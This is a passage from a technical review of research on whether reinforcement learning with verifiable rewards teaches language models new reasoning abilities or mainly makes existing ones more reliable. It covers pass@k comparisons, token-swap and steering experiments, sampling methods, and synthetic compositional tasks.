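In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that this accounts for much of the base models' apparent strength. They proposed CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They applied it to DAPO-Qwen-32B and its base model, using a smaller reasoning model to judge the chains of thought. The judge read each solution several times, and they reported results under three rules, which required it to approve the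 solution at least once, in a majority of readings, or every time.

The base model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@k, as usual, but the trained model kept a clear lead on CoT-pass@k for the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result matters more because that exam took place after the base model's training data ends, so the model can't have memorised the answers. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between Minerva and the training problems, which all had whole-number answers.

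Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding correct answers could improve reasoning. Suppose sound working leads to the right answer 90 per cent of the time and flawed working 20 per cent, and half the attempts are sound. GRPO then gives sound attempts an average advantage of about +0.7 and flawed ones about −0.7, although the program checks only the final answers. But when Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, accuracy on the easier training problems approached 100 per cent while a substantial share of the correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

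Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read solutions by hand. They looked at the hardest GSM8K problems, those a model solved in less than 5 per cent of attempts. The base model had produced at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of the 25 it had answered, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes guess without any working. The base model had valid working for 5 of 6 hard problems (they set aside one ambiguous case), and the trained model for 4 of 6. Guessing can't explain the programming results either, because a program that passes every test is almost impossible to write by luck.

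The two sets of findings are hard to compare directly. The hand checks are more reliable for each solution, but on AIME they cover only about half a dozen problems per model. Wen and colleagues checked far more solutions, but for only one trained model and with a judge that they admit makes mistakes. Such a judge might also be biased toward the fuller explanations that reasoning models write. Lucky guesses probably inflate base models' scores on AIME at large k, so the AIME crossovers are weak evidence for elicitation, weaker than the crossovers in programming.

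### Longer training

Yue and colleagues' own training runs lasted at most 450 steps, which is short by the standards of leading laboratories. Their data suggest that longer runs would not have helped, since pass@256 kept falling as training went on. Sampling 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 raised pass@128 a little, but the base model still scored higher. They left open whether training on a much larger scale could change the outcome.

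Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged training does expand what a model can solve. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) sorts the research into a "shrinkage" camp and an "expansion" camp, and places ProRL in the second. ProRL started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. It used several techniques to keep the model exploring during a long run, including periodic resets of the reference model.

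Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, later tested its models with far more attempts, up to 8,192 per problem in mathematics and 16,384 on some puzzles. Many of the gains were in reliability. On a hard graph-colouring task, the trained model was right 96 per cent of the time and its starting model 12 per cent, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, the trained model scored 28 per cent with one attempt, against 4 per cent for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30 per cent against 40 per cent.

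On three kinds of puzzle, including a planning task called BoxNet, the trained model still led at the largest number of attempts shown. Across all 3,404 benchmark questions, a later version of ProRL solved 48 that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved.

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the losses outnumber the gains by more than three to one, but the starting model had already solved 2,563 of the questions, so there were three times as many to lose as to gain. The trained model lost 6.8 per cent of the questions it could have lost and gained 5.7 per cent of those it could have gained. By this measure, long training produced losses and gains at nearly equal rates. The AIME part of the comparison is also weak evidence at these budgets, because 8,192 random guesses would almost always include the right answer.

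Longer training did not reliably turn losses in coverage into gains. Wu and colleagues found that coverage on two mathematics benchmarks rose partway through training, then ended below where it started.

### The same training can widen or narrow coverage

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, show how much the result depends on the test. They trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B-IT, on 48,000 mathematics problems using GRPO. Each run had 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each problem. They then sampled 1,024 answers to every question in six benchmarks:

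| Benchmark | Qwen pass@1024, before → after | Gemma pass@1024, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | 97.8% → 96.6% | 94.8% → 94.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 90.0% → 83.3% | 80.0% → 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 76.7% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 60.0% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 63.1% → 63.7% | 55.7% → 54.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 100% → 97.5% | 97.0% → 97.5% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 34.0% → 51.0% | 16.0% → 30.0% |

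Coverage fell in five of the six mathematics comparisons, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted, but most of these changes are tiny. Qwen's coverage fell on the 2024 AIME because of two problems, which the base model had solved three times and once, respectively, in 1,024 attempts. Its rise on the 2025 AIME also comes from two problems, one of which the trained model solved just once. Cheng and colleagues found that neither change was statistically significant.

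GPQA-Diamond does not help to compare the models at k = 1,024, because each question has four options and random guesses would include the right one 99 per cent of the time after 16 attempts. The base model's perfect score shows that it varied its answers enough to choose the correct option at least once on every question. The trained Qwen model was more accurate with one attempt (46 against 37 per cent), but it scored lower at 1,024 because it never chose the correct option on a few questions.

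BoxNet is the strongest evidence on the other side. The model has to plan a sequence of moves that brings coloured boxes to their targets, so guessing is of little use. Qwen's coverage rose from 34 to 51 of 100 problems after training on mathematics alone, and to 67 when Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems. The base model solved only four more problems between 256 and 1,024 attempts. If it had kept gaining four problems for each fourfold increase in attempts, it would have needed several hundred thousand attempts to reach 51.

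The clearest single case is Gemma's performance on a BoxNet problem that requires moving a blue box to a neighbouring square before delivering it. The original model failed in all 1,024 attempts, while the trained model succeeded in 749. The original model's success rate was therefore below 0.29 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, so training multiplied it by at least 250. Cheng and colleagues compared one answer from each model. Both plans were in the correct format, but the original model's plan delivered only one of the three boxes, so better formatting does not explain the difference between those two answers.

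Training can also cause losses as large as its gains. The base Qwen model solved one programming problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics and code, it failed every time because all its programs ran too slowly. The base model had solved the problem in more than a third of its attempts, so this loss fits poorly with the idea that reward training only makes existing abilities more reliable.

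The BoxNet results amount to new abilities for anyone limited to about a thousand attempts. A sceptic can still say that the base model already had the necessary strategies at very low probability. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with a fixed set of strategies, changing how often the model picks each one can raise or lower coverage. Wider coverage is therefore compatible with elicitation, but the proof can't show that training never creates a strategy, because it assumes that the set is fixed.

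### Fewer routes, and some that the samples lacked

To see how the solutions themselves had changed, Cheng and colleagues took 240 questions from the five benchmarks other than BoxNet and from LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark. They collected 16 answers to each question from Qwen before and after the mathematics training. A language model described the strategy behind each answer, then grouped the answers by "route", without being told which version of Qwen had written them. Solving an equation and searching every case would count as different routes, while the same method in different notation would count as one.

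The trained model used an average of 2.66 routes per question, compared with the base model's 3.24, which supports the view that training narrows a model's choices. But 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers (487 of 3,840) used a route that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, for example, the base model compared pairs of positions directly in all 16 answers, while the trained model used binary search, a faster method, in 11 of its 16.

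Sixteen samples are too few to show that a route is new. If the base model takes a route in 5 per cent of its answers, a batch of 16 has a 44 per cent chance of missing it. At 1 per cent, the chance is 85 per cent. If none of the 16 answers takes the route, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the base model uses it less than about 17 per cent of the time. Binary search is also a standard textbook technique, so the trained model almost certainly didn't invent it, but it may have learned to use it on a kind of problem where the base model rarely did.

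A second batch of 16 answers from the base model would also contain routes missing from the first. A standard statistical estimate of the share of such answers is the number of routes that appear exactly once in the first batch, divided by 16. If the average question had one route that appeared only once, about 6 per cent of the new answers would look novel without any training. If it had two, the figure would be 12.5 per cent, close to the 12.7 per cent that Cheng and colleagues found for the trained model. Comparing the trained model with a second batch from the base model would show how much of the 12.7 per cent is due to training.

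## Which choices reward training changes inside a solution

Counting solved problems treats each solution as a single unit. In a closer comparison, the base model and the trained model are given the same partly written solution, and they nearly always continue it with the same token. Supporters of the elicitation view see this as strong evidence, because it seems to leave very little that reward training could have taught.

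### Where a solution branches

Token entropy measures how uncertain a model is about its next token:

entropy = −Σ p × ln p

where p is the probability of each token and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability. It is about 0.008 if one token has 99.9 per cent and another has the rest, and about 0.67 if two tokens split the probability 60 to 40.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. About half had entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had entropy above 0.672. Word endings and pieces of formulas were among the most predictable tokens, while words such as "however", "suppose" and "thus", which often begin a new step, were among the least predictable. In the earlier example of adding primes, a model that has written "58 +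 19 =" will almost certainly write 77 next. After that it might state the answer, check for a missing prime or start again by another method.

Most of the benefit of reward training also comes from these branch points. Wang, Yu and colleagues ran reward training but updated the model using only the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy. An 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as with full training, and a 32-billion-parameter model did better, by 7.7 points on AIME 2024 and 11 points on AIME 2025. Using only the other 80 per cent of tokens worked much worse.

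### Swapping tokens between the two models

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, counted the choices that reward training changes. For each of four pairs of base and trained models, they had the base model solve the MATH-500 problems, always writing its most probable token. At each position they recorded which token the trained model gave the highest probability after the same text. One of the trained models was trained with PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies.

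| Base model and training | Different token, within base model's top five | Different token, outside top five | Average rank of the trained model's token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.09% | 0.02% | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 1.03% | 0.01% | 2.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 3.96% | 0.12% | 2.39 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.29% | 0.02% | 2.25 |

The models' top choices differed at about 1 to 4 per cent of positions, where the trained model's top choice was usually the base model's second or third. Entropy at these positions was roughly 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere. The paper's text states that no trained model's top choice fell outside the base model's top five, but its table gives the small figures above for such cases. For the PPO model, these cases make up about 3 per cent of all changes, or 12 tokens in a 10,000-token solution.

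Akgül and colleagues then reran the base model, using the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed. This reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly for all four pairs. Using a random token from the base model's top 20 instead did no better than leaving the base model alone, and often did worse.

The exact match is unsurprising because it follows from the design. Both models always take their most probable token, and the experiment inserts the trained model's choice wherever they disagree, so the result should be the trained model's own solution, word for word. The experiment does show how few insertions this takes, and the random control shows that it matters which token is inserted.

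A more informative version of the test inserted the trained model's token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2, without checking whether the models disagreed. This affected 1.2 to 8.3 per cent of tokens. The result matched the trained model for one pair of models, came close for another, and improved on the base model for the other two. The base model's uncertainty is therefore a fairly good guide to where training will change its choices.

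Two other experiments avoid the built-in match because the base model picks its own tokens at random except where the experimenters intervene. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Qwen3-4B solved 10 per cent of 120 AIME problems before training and 19.3 per cent after. The base model reached 18.4 per cent when it used the trained model's token at about 4 per cent of positions.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared two ways of training Qwen2.5-32B. The base model solved 8 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems. The milder recipe raised this to about 25 per cent, and the base model reached the same level when it took about 38 tokens per solution from the trained model. The stronger recipe, DAPO, raised it to 44 per cent, which the base model matched with about 280 tokens per solution from the DAPO model. When the DAPO model instead took about 173 tokens per solution from the base model, its accuracy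 fell back to about 8 per cent. In both directions, accuracy changed gradually as the number of swapped tokens increased.

DAPO also made larger changes, overriding some of the base model's high-probability predictions. At positions where the two models differed substantially, about 5 per cent of the DAPO model's preferred tokens had a probability below 1 per cent in the base model.

Most of the borrowed tokens look trivial. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* examined 38 successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed 16 times in a row. Three-quarters of the textual changes were ordinary differences in wording, and under 3 per cent were words such as "Wait" that often come before a check. Making the base model write "Wait" by a fixed rule cut its accuracy from 10 to 4.5 per cent. The benefit seems to depend on pausing at the right moments and on many small changes that are hard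 to interpret.

### A small adapter and a cheap substitute

Akgül and colleagues also tested how much the network's weights must change to produce the new choices. They attached an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to each base model and trained only the adapter to imitate the reward-trained model's token probabilities on 100 problems. The adapter added 0.27 to 0.49 per cent to the model's parameter count, and with it the base model matched the reward-trained model's accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K.

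A small fraction of a network can still hold a lot of information. The adapter for the smallest model had 8.7 million parameters, or about 17 megabytes at the usual precision, as much as some thirty novels in plain text. The fact that 100 problems were enough to train it is more telling than its size. Earlier work had found that the largest component of the change to each weight matrix carries most of the gain in mathematics. But when Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) kept only that component, in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, scores for following instructions, general knowledge and safety mostly fell by a few points.

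If reward training only adjusts uncertain choices, a method that needs much less compute might have the same effect. Akgül and colleagues built such a method, ReasonMaxxer. The base model makes 20 attempts at each of 150 problems, and the method keeps 50 problems with both successes and failures. It marks the high-entropy positions in the 1,000 attempts at those problems, then trains an adapter to make the marked tokens more likely if they came from a success and less likely if they came from a failure. A penalty keeps the trained model close to the base model at all other positions.

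Training Qwen2.5-7B with ReasonMaxxer cost about $5 and raised its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 35.1 to 47.2 per cent. Two public models that other groups had trained by reward from the same base averaged 41.0 and 48.5 per cent, at estimated costs of $600 and $6,300. On Qwen2.5-32B, ReasonMaxxer averaged 44.0 per cent for $25, against 43.6 per cent for Open-Reasoner-Zero, whose training cost an estimated $103,000.

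The comparison at 32 billion parameters is doubtful. Akgül and colleagues measured Open-Reasoner-Zero at 64.6 per cent on MATH-500, about the same as ReasonMaxxer's 63.6. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.8 per cent for the same trained model. The two groups' scores for the base model were much closer, at 54.8 and 61.1 per cent. The groups used different prompts and grading methods, and a plain prompt may not suit a model that learned to answer in another format. ReasonMaxxer may therefore fall well short of what reward training achieved at this size.

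ReasonMaxxer is also closer to reward training than the label "RL-free" suggests. It learns from right-or-wrong rewards on the model's own attempts and calculates advantages as GRPO does, so it is in effect one round of reward training concentrated on the uncertain tokens. Its results suggest that one round captures much of what some small training runs achieve. They don't show what many rounds could add, because ReasonMaxxer never samples from the improved model.

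### Sampling the base model differently

If training only strengthens preferences the base model already has, a different way of sampling from that model should produce similar gains without training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tested this by raising the probability of each complete solution to the fourth power and rescaling. A solution that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

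Lowering the temperature has a different effect, because it sharpens one token at a time. For example, a model might begin a solution with "Suppose" 40 per cent of the time and then always continue in the same way. The other 60 per cent of the time, it begins with "Let" and continues in one of three equally likely ways. Raising the first token's probabilities to the fourth power makes the model choose "Let" about 84 per cent of the time. Raising the probabilities of whole solutions to the fourth power instead makes it choose "Suppose" about 84 per cent of the time, because that solution is twice as probable as any other.

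Calculating this exactly would require the probability of every possible solution, so Karan and Du approximated it. The model writes part of a solution, and the algorithm repeatedly picks a random point, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps either the old or the new version according to their probabilities. Nothing in the process checks the answer. It uses nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with one final answer per problem, the results were:

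| Benchmark | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO on mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| GPQA (science) | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from lowering the temperature alone, so ordinary sampling understated what the base model could do. On MATH-500, GRPO scored 9.5 points higher than low-temperature sampling, and power sampling scored 5.8 points higher. The base model's probabilities evidently contain a good deal of information about which solutions are right.

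They seem to contain less on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* found no consistent gain from power sampling on AIME, although it allowed longer solutions than the original experiments did. Sharpening favours the solutions the base model already finds most probable, which may well be wrong on problems it usually fails. The sampler may also be at fault, since the share of solutions without a final answer rose from 12 to 22 per cent. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) reports better results from rewriting at high-entropy positions than at random ones.

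In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) used an even simpler intervention, fixing the first two tokens of every answer and letting the base model write the rest. With an opening that ended in "Okay", Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42 to 78 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for its reward-trained version. The word's effect came from the model's mid-training data, where "Okay" began 83 per cent of the synthetic worked solutions. When the researchers repeated part of the mid-training with "chicken" in place of "okay", accuracy with the opening "Chicken" rose from 2.4 to 37.2 per cent.

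For Olmo on MATH-500, reward training mostly made the model start the kind of working that developers had already taught it. How the answer starts accounts for less of the gain on harder problems. In the AIME experiment with Qwen3-4B, beginning every answer with "Alright" recovered 35 per cent of the gain from training, and later choices contributed more.

### Steering the base model with the trained model's signals

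Venhoff and colleagues tried to rebuild the difference between base and trained models from a few interpretable parts. They used the trained model's internal activity to sort its sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking an intermediate result. For each kind they found a steering vector, a set of numbers that can be added to the base model's internal activity to make it more likely to take that kind of step.

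The base model then wrote the solutions. Wherever its preferred token differed from the trained model's, the trained model's activity determined which vector to add. In the four pairs where the model had learned by reward alone, this method steered about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens and recovered an average of 76 per cent of the accuracy gain. For four models trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions, it recovered only 11 per cent. Random vectors made the base model worse.

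Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reward training mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while training by imitation also changes the kinds of reasoning. The contrast between the two groups of models is good evidence that the training methods have different effects, though the researchers acknowledge that better steering might recover more from the models trained by imitation.

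The larger models fell below the 76 per cent average on harder problems. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter models recovered about 90 per cent of the gain on GSM8K's school problems, but only 49 to 60 per cent on the two harder sets. The shortfall could come from imperfect steering or from something that reward training added. Knowing when to use a method is also a large part of mathematical ability, since a student who has learned every technique can still fail by choosing the wrong one.

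### Why a few changed tokens can produce a new solution

Because reward training makes only a small number of changes, Akgül and colleagues infer that it selects among solutions the base model already has and does not teach new capabilities. That evidence is not enough, because better choices among familiar options can add up to a new capability. In many chess positions, a grandmaster's move would be among the first five a competent amateur considers, but the grandmaster wins by choosing better among them forty times in a row.

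Training that changes 2 per cent of the tokens in a 10,000-token solution changes 200 tokens. Choosing among the base model's five most likely tokens at each of those points allows about 10^140 solutions, so staying within the top five rules out very little. Suppose the base model gives the trained model's token a 30 per cent probability at each point. No single choice would look unusual, but the base model would make all 200 choices only about once in 10^105 attempts.

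Token-by-token comparisons miss this because they give the base model the text that the trained model has already written. When the base model ranks the trained model's 150th token second, it has been given the previous 149, which it might never have produced by itself.

But the right measure of what a model can do is the total probability of all correct solutions, which is its success rate per attempt, rather than the probability of one exact solution. Even if the trained model gave each of those 200 tokens a 90 per cent probability, it would write that exact text only about once in 1.4 billion attempts. It could still solve the problem every time, because many other wordings and methods lead to a correct answer. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) treats coverage, the probability a model places on good answers, as what determines whether post-training and repeated sampling can succeed.

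Small changes can still have an enormous effect on this total if enough of the decisions matter, because errors compound, as they did in the sum of the primes below 1,000. If a solution fails when any of its 200 decisions is wrong, cutting the error rate per decision from 10 to 1 per cent raises the success rate from 1 in 1.4 billion to 13 per cent. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one, so it exaggerates the effect for models that check their work.

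The measured effects are much smaller on the benchmarks that researchers have studied this way. In the AIME experiment with Qwen3-4B, about 250 borrowed tokens per solution raised accuracy only from 10 to 18 per cent, so most of them can't have been decisive. The base model also solved as many of the problems as the trained model when each had 256 attempts, so training mostly made the model more reliable at finding solutions already within its reach. On the earlier BoxNet problem with the blue box, training raised Gemma's success rate from below 0.3 per cent to 73 per cent. A comparison there might also find that only a few per cent of tokens had changed, so we can't tell from the proportion of changed tokens whether a solution was already within reach.

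### Small models and short training runs

Nearly all of these experiments used open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and most tested mathematics. *Ring-Zero* (2026) has since applied reward training directly to a base model with a trillion parameters, but the token comparisons only cover models with up to 32 billion. Venhoff and colleagues limited solutions to 2,048 tokens, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* limited them to 8,192, whereas current models can work on a task for hours. Even Open-Reasoner-Zero's estimated cost of $103,000 is about a tenth of the early estimate for R1's reward training.

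More training may change the pattern. On the same base model and the same AIME problems, matching DAPO took about seven times as many borrowed tokens per solution as matching the milder recipe, partly because DAPO's solutions were longer. The proportion of borrowed tokens was also twice as high, at 7.8 per cent for DAPO and 3.9 per cent for the milder recipe. Two recipes are too few to establish a trend, but the difference is a reason not to assume that the 1 to 4 per cent in small models also holds for frontier systems.

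## What reward training can build from what pretraining supplies

Reward training could give a model new abilities even if it only makes familiar steps more reliable. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time. It then gets all five right in only 0.24 per cent of attempts. If training raises the rate for each step to 70 per cent, the model solves the whole problem in 16.8 per cent of attempts. The relative gain grows quickly with the number of steps:

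| Steps | Success at 30% per step | Success at 70% per step | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 2.3 times |
| 2 | 9% | 49% | 5.4 times |
| 5 | 0.24% | 16.8% | 69 times |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 2.8% | 4,800 times |
| 20 | 1 in 29 billion | 0.08% | 23 million times |

As in the earlier examples, this arithmetic assumes that the steps are independent and that a single mistake ruins the attempt.

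### Training on single operations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested whether this happens in practice. They generated exercises in four unusual algebraic systems, so that models could not have memorised the answers. In one system, each element is a sequence of three letters, and combining two elements means adding the alphabet positions of their corresponding letters, counting A as 0 and returning to A after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B.

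They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models for 100 steps of GRPO on 3,200 single-operation exercises from each system, then tested them on 800 expressions with two to five operations. A problem counted as beyond a model if the model failed all 128 attempts before training, and as within its ability if it succeeded at least one time in eight after training. Training moved 22.6 per cent of the problems from the first group to the second, and the models solved these about 60 per cent of the time on average.

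The multiplication argument also predicted which expressions the models would solve. For each expression, Wang and colleagues measured the model's success rate on every operation separately and multiplied the rates together. For the trained models, the correlation between this product and success on the whole expression ranged from 0.69 to 0.96.

Failing 128 times is weak evidence that an ability is absent. In the paper's own example, a problem has five steps and the model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time. That model would solve the problem at least once in 128 attempts about 27 per cent of the time, and in 1,024 attempts about 92 per cent. This test would therefore usually miss an ability that the test used by Yue and colleagues would usually detect. 128 failures rule out only success rates above about 2.3 per cent. A rise from 2.3 to 60 per cent is very useful, but the elicitation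 view predicts it too.

The models' average reward on single operations started near zero and then rose steeply, so they may have failed at first because they had to learn the notation or the answer format, as well as because they were poor at multi-step arithmetic. Despite their gains, the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had previously done well, while the Qwen models mostly kept the skills they had.

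### Combining known skills

A chain of similar operations is a simple kind of combination. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan and colleagues tested whether a model that knows two functions can learn to apply one to the result of the other. In *Primitives and Paths* (2026), Qu reports that the researchers first taught a model functions such as f and g individually, withholding the combination f(g(x)), and that reward training then helped the model acquire the combination and use what it had learned in new settings.

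This is some of the best-known evidence that reward training adds abilities, but two later papers question how much it shows. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, point out that the experiment started from a large pretrained model, which may already have learned from its pretraining text how to combine functions in general. Reward training would then only have had to strengthen that ability. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, object that applying functions one after another tests whether a model can extend a familiar procedure, not whether it can find a new structure.

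Park and colleagues separated these two abilities with Countdown puzzles, in which the model must use each of a set of numbers once to write an expression that equals a target. For example, if the numbers are 4, 3, 2 and 2 and the target is 16, one answer is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three or four numbers. With 32 attempts per puzzle, the trained models solved 68 to 75 per cent of puzzles with five numbers and 41 to 45 per cent of those with six.

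To test for new structures, the researchers removed from training every puzzle whose solution had the form A ÷ B + C, along with its four-number extensions, such as A ÷ B + C + D. The base models could write expressions of this form, but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even when allowed 512 times the training budget. After training on the remaining puzzles, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used the missing forms correctly, learning the three-number form first and the longer ones later. It had learned to tell when a structure would help, which resembles the earlier finding that reward training teaches a model when to use the kinds of reasoning it already has.

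Some structures stayed harder than others of the same length. In A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), the model has to write the first division sign before the more complicated part. The 1.5-billion-parameter model got 61 per cent of four-number expressions right when the longer part came after the main division sign, 77 per cent when it came first, and 88 per cent when the two sides were equally long. Park and colleagues call this need to look ahead a fundamental barrier. Their results for larger models suggest a less serious obstacle, because the gap between the two unequal forms shrank from 16 points to 3 in the 7-billion-parameter model, and for subtraction it disappeared.

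Park and colleagues found a similar shift in formal mathematics. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model that writes computer-checkable proofs, had learned from example proofs, 35 per cent of which put most of the work in the second of two subtasks. After reward training, 29 per cent of its own proofs for the same problems did so. The comparison is indirect because the researchers had the example proofs but not the model from before reward training. They also take no position on whether training introduces new reasoning or brings back old reasoning.

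### New strategies did not appear by themselves

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, found much less transfer in mathematics. They wrote 40 problem generators, covering topics from algebra to geometry, and used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems at a time. They then tested the model on problems that differed from the training problems in a controlled way.

Harder versions of familiar problems gave the best results. For one kind of logic puzzle, accuracy rose by 53 points on examples more complex than any in training. But the gains faded as problems became harder still. When the model looked for common factors of large numbers, its accuracy at the hardest level stayed at 3 per cent, even after training on all four levels below it.

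Training was less effective at teaching the model to combine skills. It raised accuracy on one type of geometry problem by nearly 70 percentage points, and the model often mastered both skills in a pair. But on problems that required both skills together, most gains were small, and accuracy didn't improve on problems that combined common factors with polynomial roots. The largest gains, on two other pairs, were 7.5 and 15 points. When Sun and colleagues replaced either skill in those pairs with a related one, most of the benefit disappeared.

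The hardest test used problems that look familiar but need a different method. In one training exercise, the model has to count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, which it can do by working through cases. In the corresponding test problem, it has to count the n-letter words that can be made from three different letters, with n − 1 copies of each available. Working through cases is impractical for a general n. The quick method is to count all 3^n words and subtract the three that repeat one letter throughout, since only those use too many copies, which gives 3^n − 3.

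Accuracy on such problems was near zero in most settings, both before and after training. It rose by 10 points in one setting, but the model was still using the old method and solved only variants simple enough for that method. In another setting, which involved matrix rank, training lowered accuracy by 30 points from about 70 per cent.

This is good evidence that practising old strategies does not produce new ones as a by-product. It is weaker evidence about whether reward training can produce them, because the experiment never rewarded the model for using a new strategy. The familiar method worked on the training problems, so training would tend to strengthen it.

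### When only a new method earns the reward

Abdulsalam and colleagues set up the opposite situation, where the familiar method would often fail. They pretrained a small model from scratch on an artificial language in which a letter can stand for a longer string. If "c" stands for "ae" and "a" stands for "bc", the model can shorten "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". The pretraining data contained only single replacements, in both directions.

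In reward training, the model had to reduce a long string to one particular letter within 256 tokens. For 40 per cent of the problems, making one replacement at a time would exceed that limit. The model first got better at single replacements, then started to merge them, going straight from "bae" to "a". By about training step 12,500, it used these shortcuts more often than single replacements. It also learned to make several unconnected replacements at once.

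The pretrained model made 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 hardest test problems and failed every time. Those 32,768 failures put its average success rate below about 0.01 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. After reward training, the model could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts. The researchers knew the whole grammar and all the pretraining data, so they could check that the shortcuts were valid and that pretraining had not demonstrated them.

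Learning from failures mattered. Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model only on its successful attempts. This worked faster at first but then stalled. The reward depended on the format and the final letter, so an attempt could succeed despite containing an invalid replacement, and fine-tuning taught the model to copy the mistake. GRPO also learns from failures, where invalid replacements were more common, so it made those replacements less likely.

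Training clearly built new procedures, but the token limit makes this result a little less dramatic than it sounds. With a higher limit, the pretrained model might have solved some of the hard problems one replacement at a time.

Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. They gave the logical operations meaningless names so that the model could not recall textbook rules, and fine-tuned it to simplify circuits one operation at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted the token limit, but hardly any that needed shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 in four groups of increasing difficulty, with 16 attempts each. Each solution used at least one valid shortcut.

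The trained model also used a simplification that no example had shown and no training problem had required. It replaced "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" with X, which is valid because "Y exclusive-or Y" is always false. It did this correctly in 7 of the 9 circuits where the researchers looked for it. The step resembles the rules the model had practised, which also remove a part with a constant value, but it is a new step rather than a more frequent use of old ones.

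Whether the shortcuts emerged at all depended on pretraining. The researchers compared two sets of pretraining data in which shortening steps were about equally common. The model pretrained on one set developed the shortcuts. The model pretrained on the other did not, because its data had too few shortening steps directly after one another.

### How the base model sets the returns

A chess study shows in more detail how pretraining affects what reward training achieves. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on the moves of human games. They fine-tuned the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move, then trained them with rewards on chess puzzles. A model earned the reward only if every move in its solution was correct.

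The models that were better at predicting human moves did better on puzzles after reward training. The rank correlation between pretraining loss (the prediction error on unseen games) and later puzzle accuracy was −0.93 when the models had received little reward training and −0.99 when they had received the most. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. Shen and colleagues summarise both effects in one equation:

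accuracy = f(pretraining loss) + g(model size, pretraining tokens) × log₁₀(C ÷ C₀)

where C is the compute spent on reward training, C₀ is a fixed reference amount, and f and g are functions fitted to the results. Each tenfold increase in C adds the same amount to accuracy, and that amount is larger for models with more pretraining. The equation holds only while accuracy is well short of its maximum. A language model with a billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, followed a similar pattern when the researchers compared 14 points in its pretraining.

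The best split of compute between pretraining and reward training changed as budgets grew. For a model with 20 million parameters, the share used for reward training in the best runs rose from 5 to 32 per cent. At small budgets, starting reward training early gave worse results because the extra reward training didn't make up for the weaker base model.

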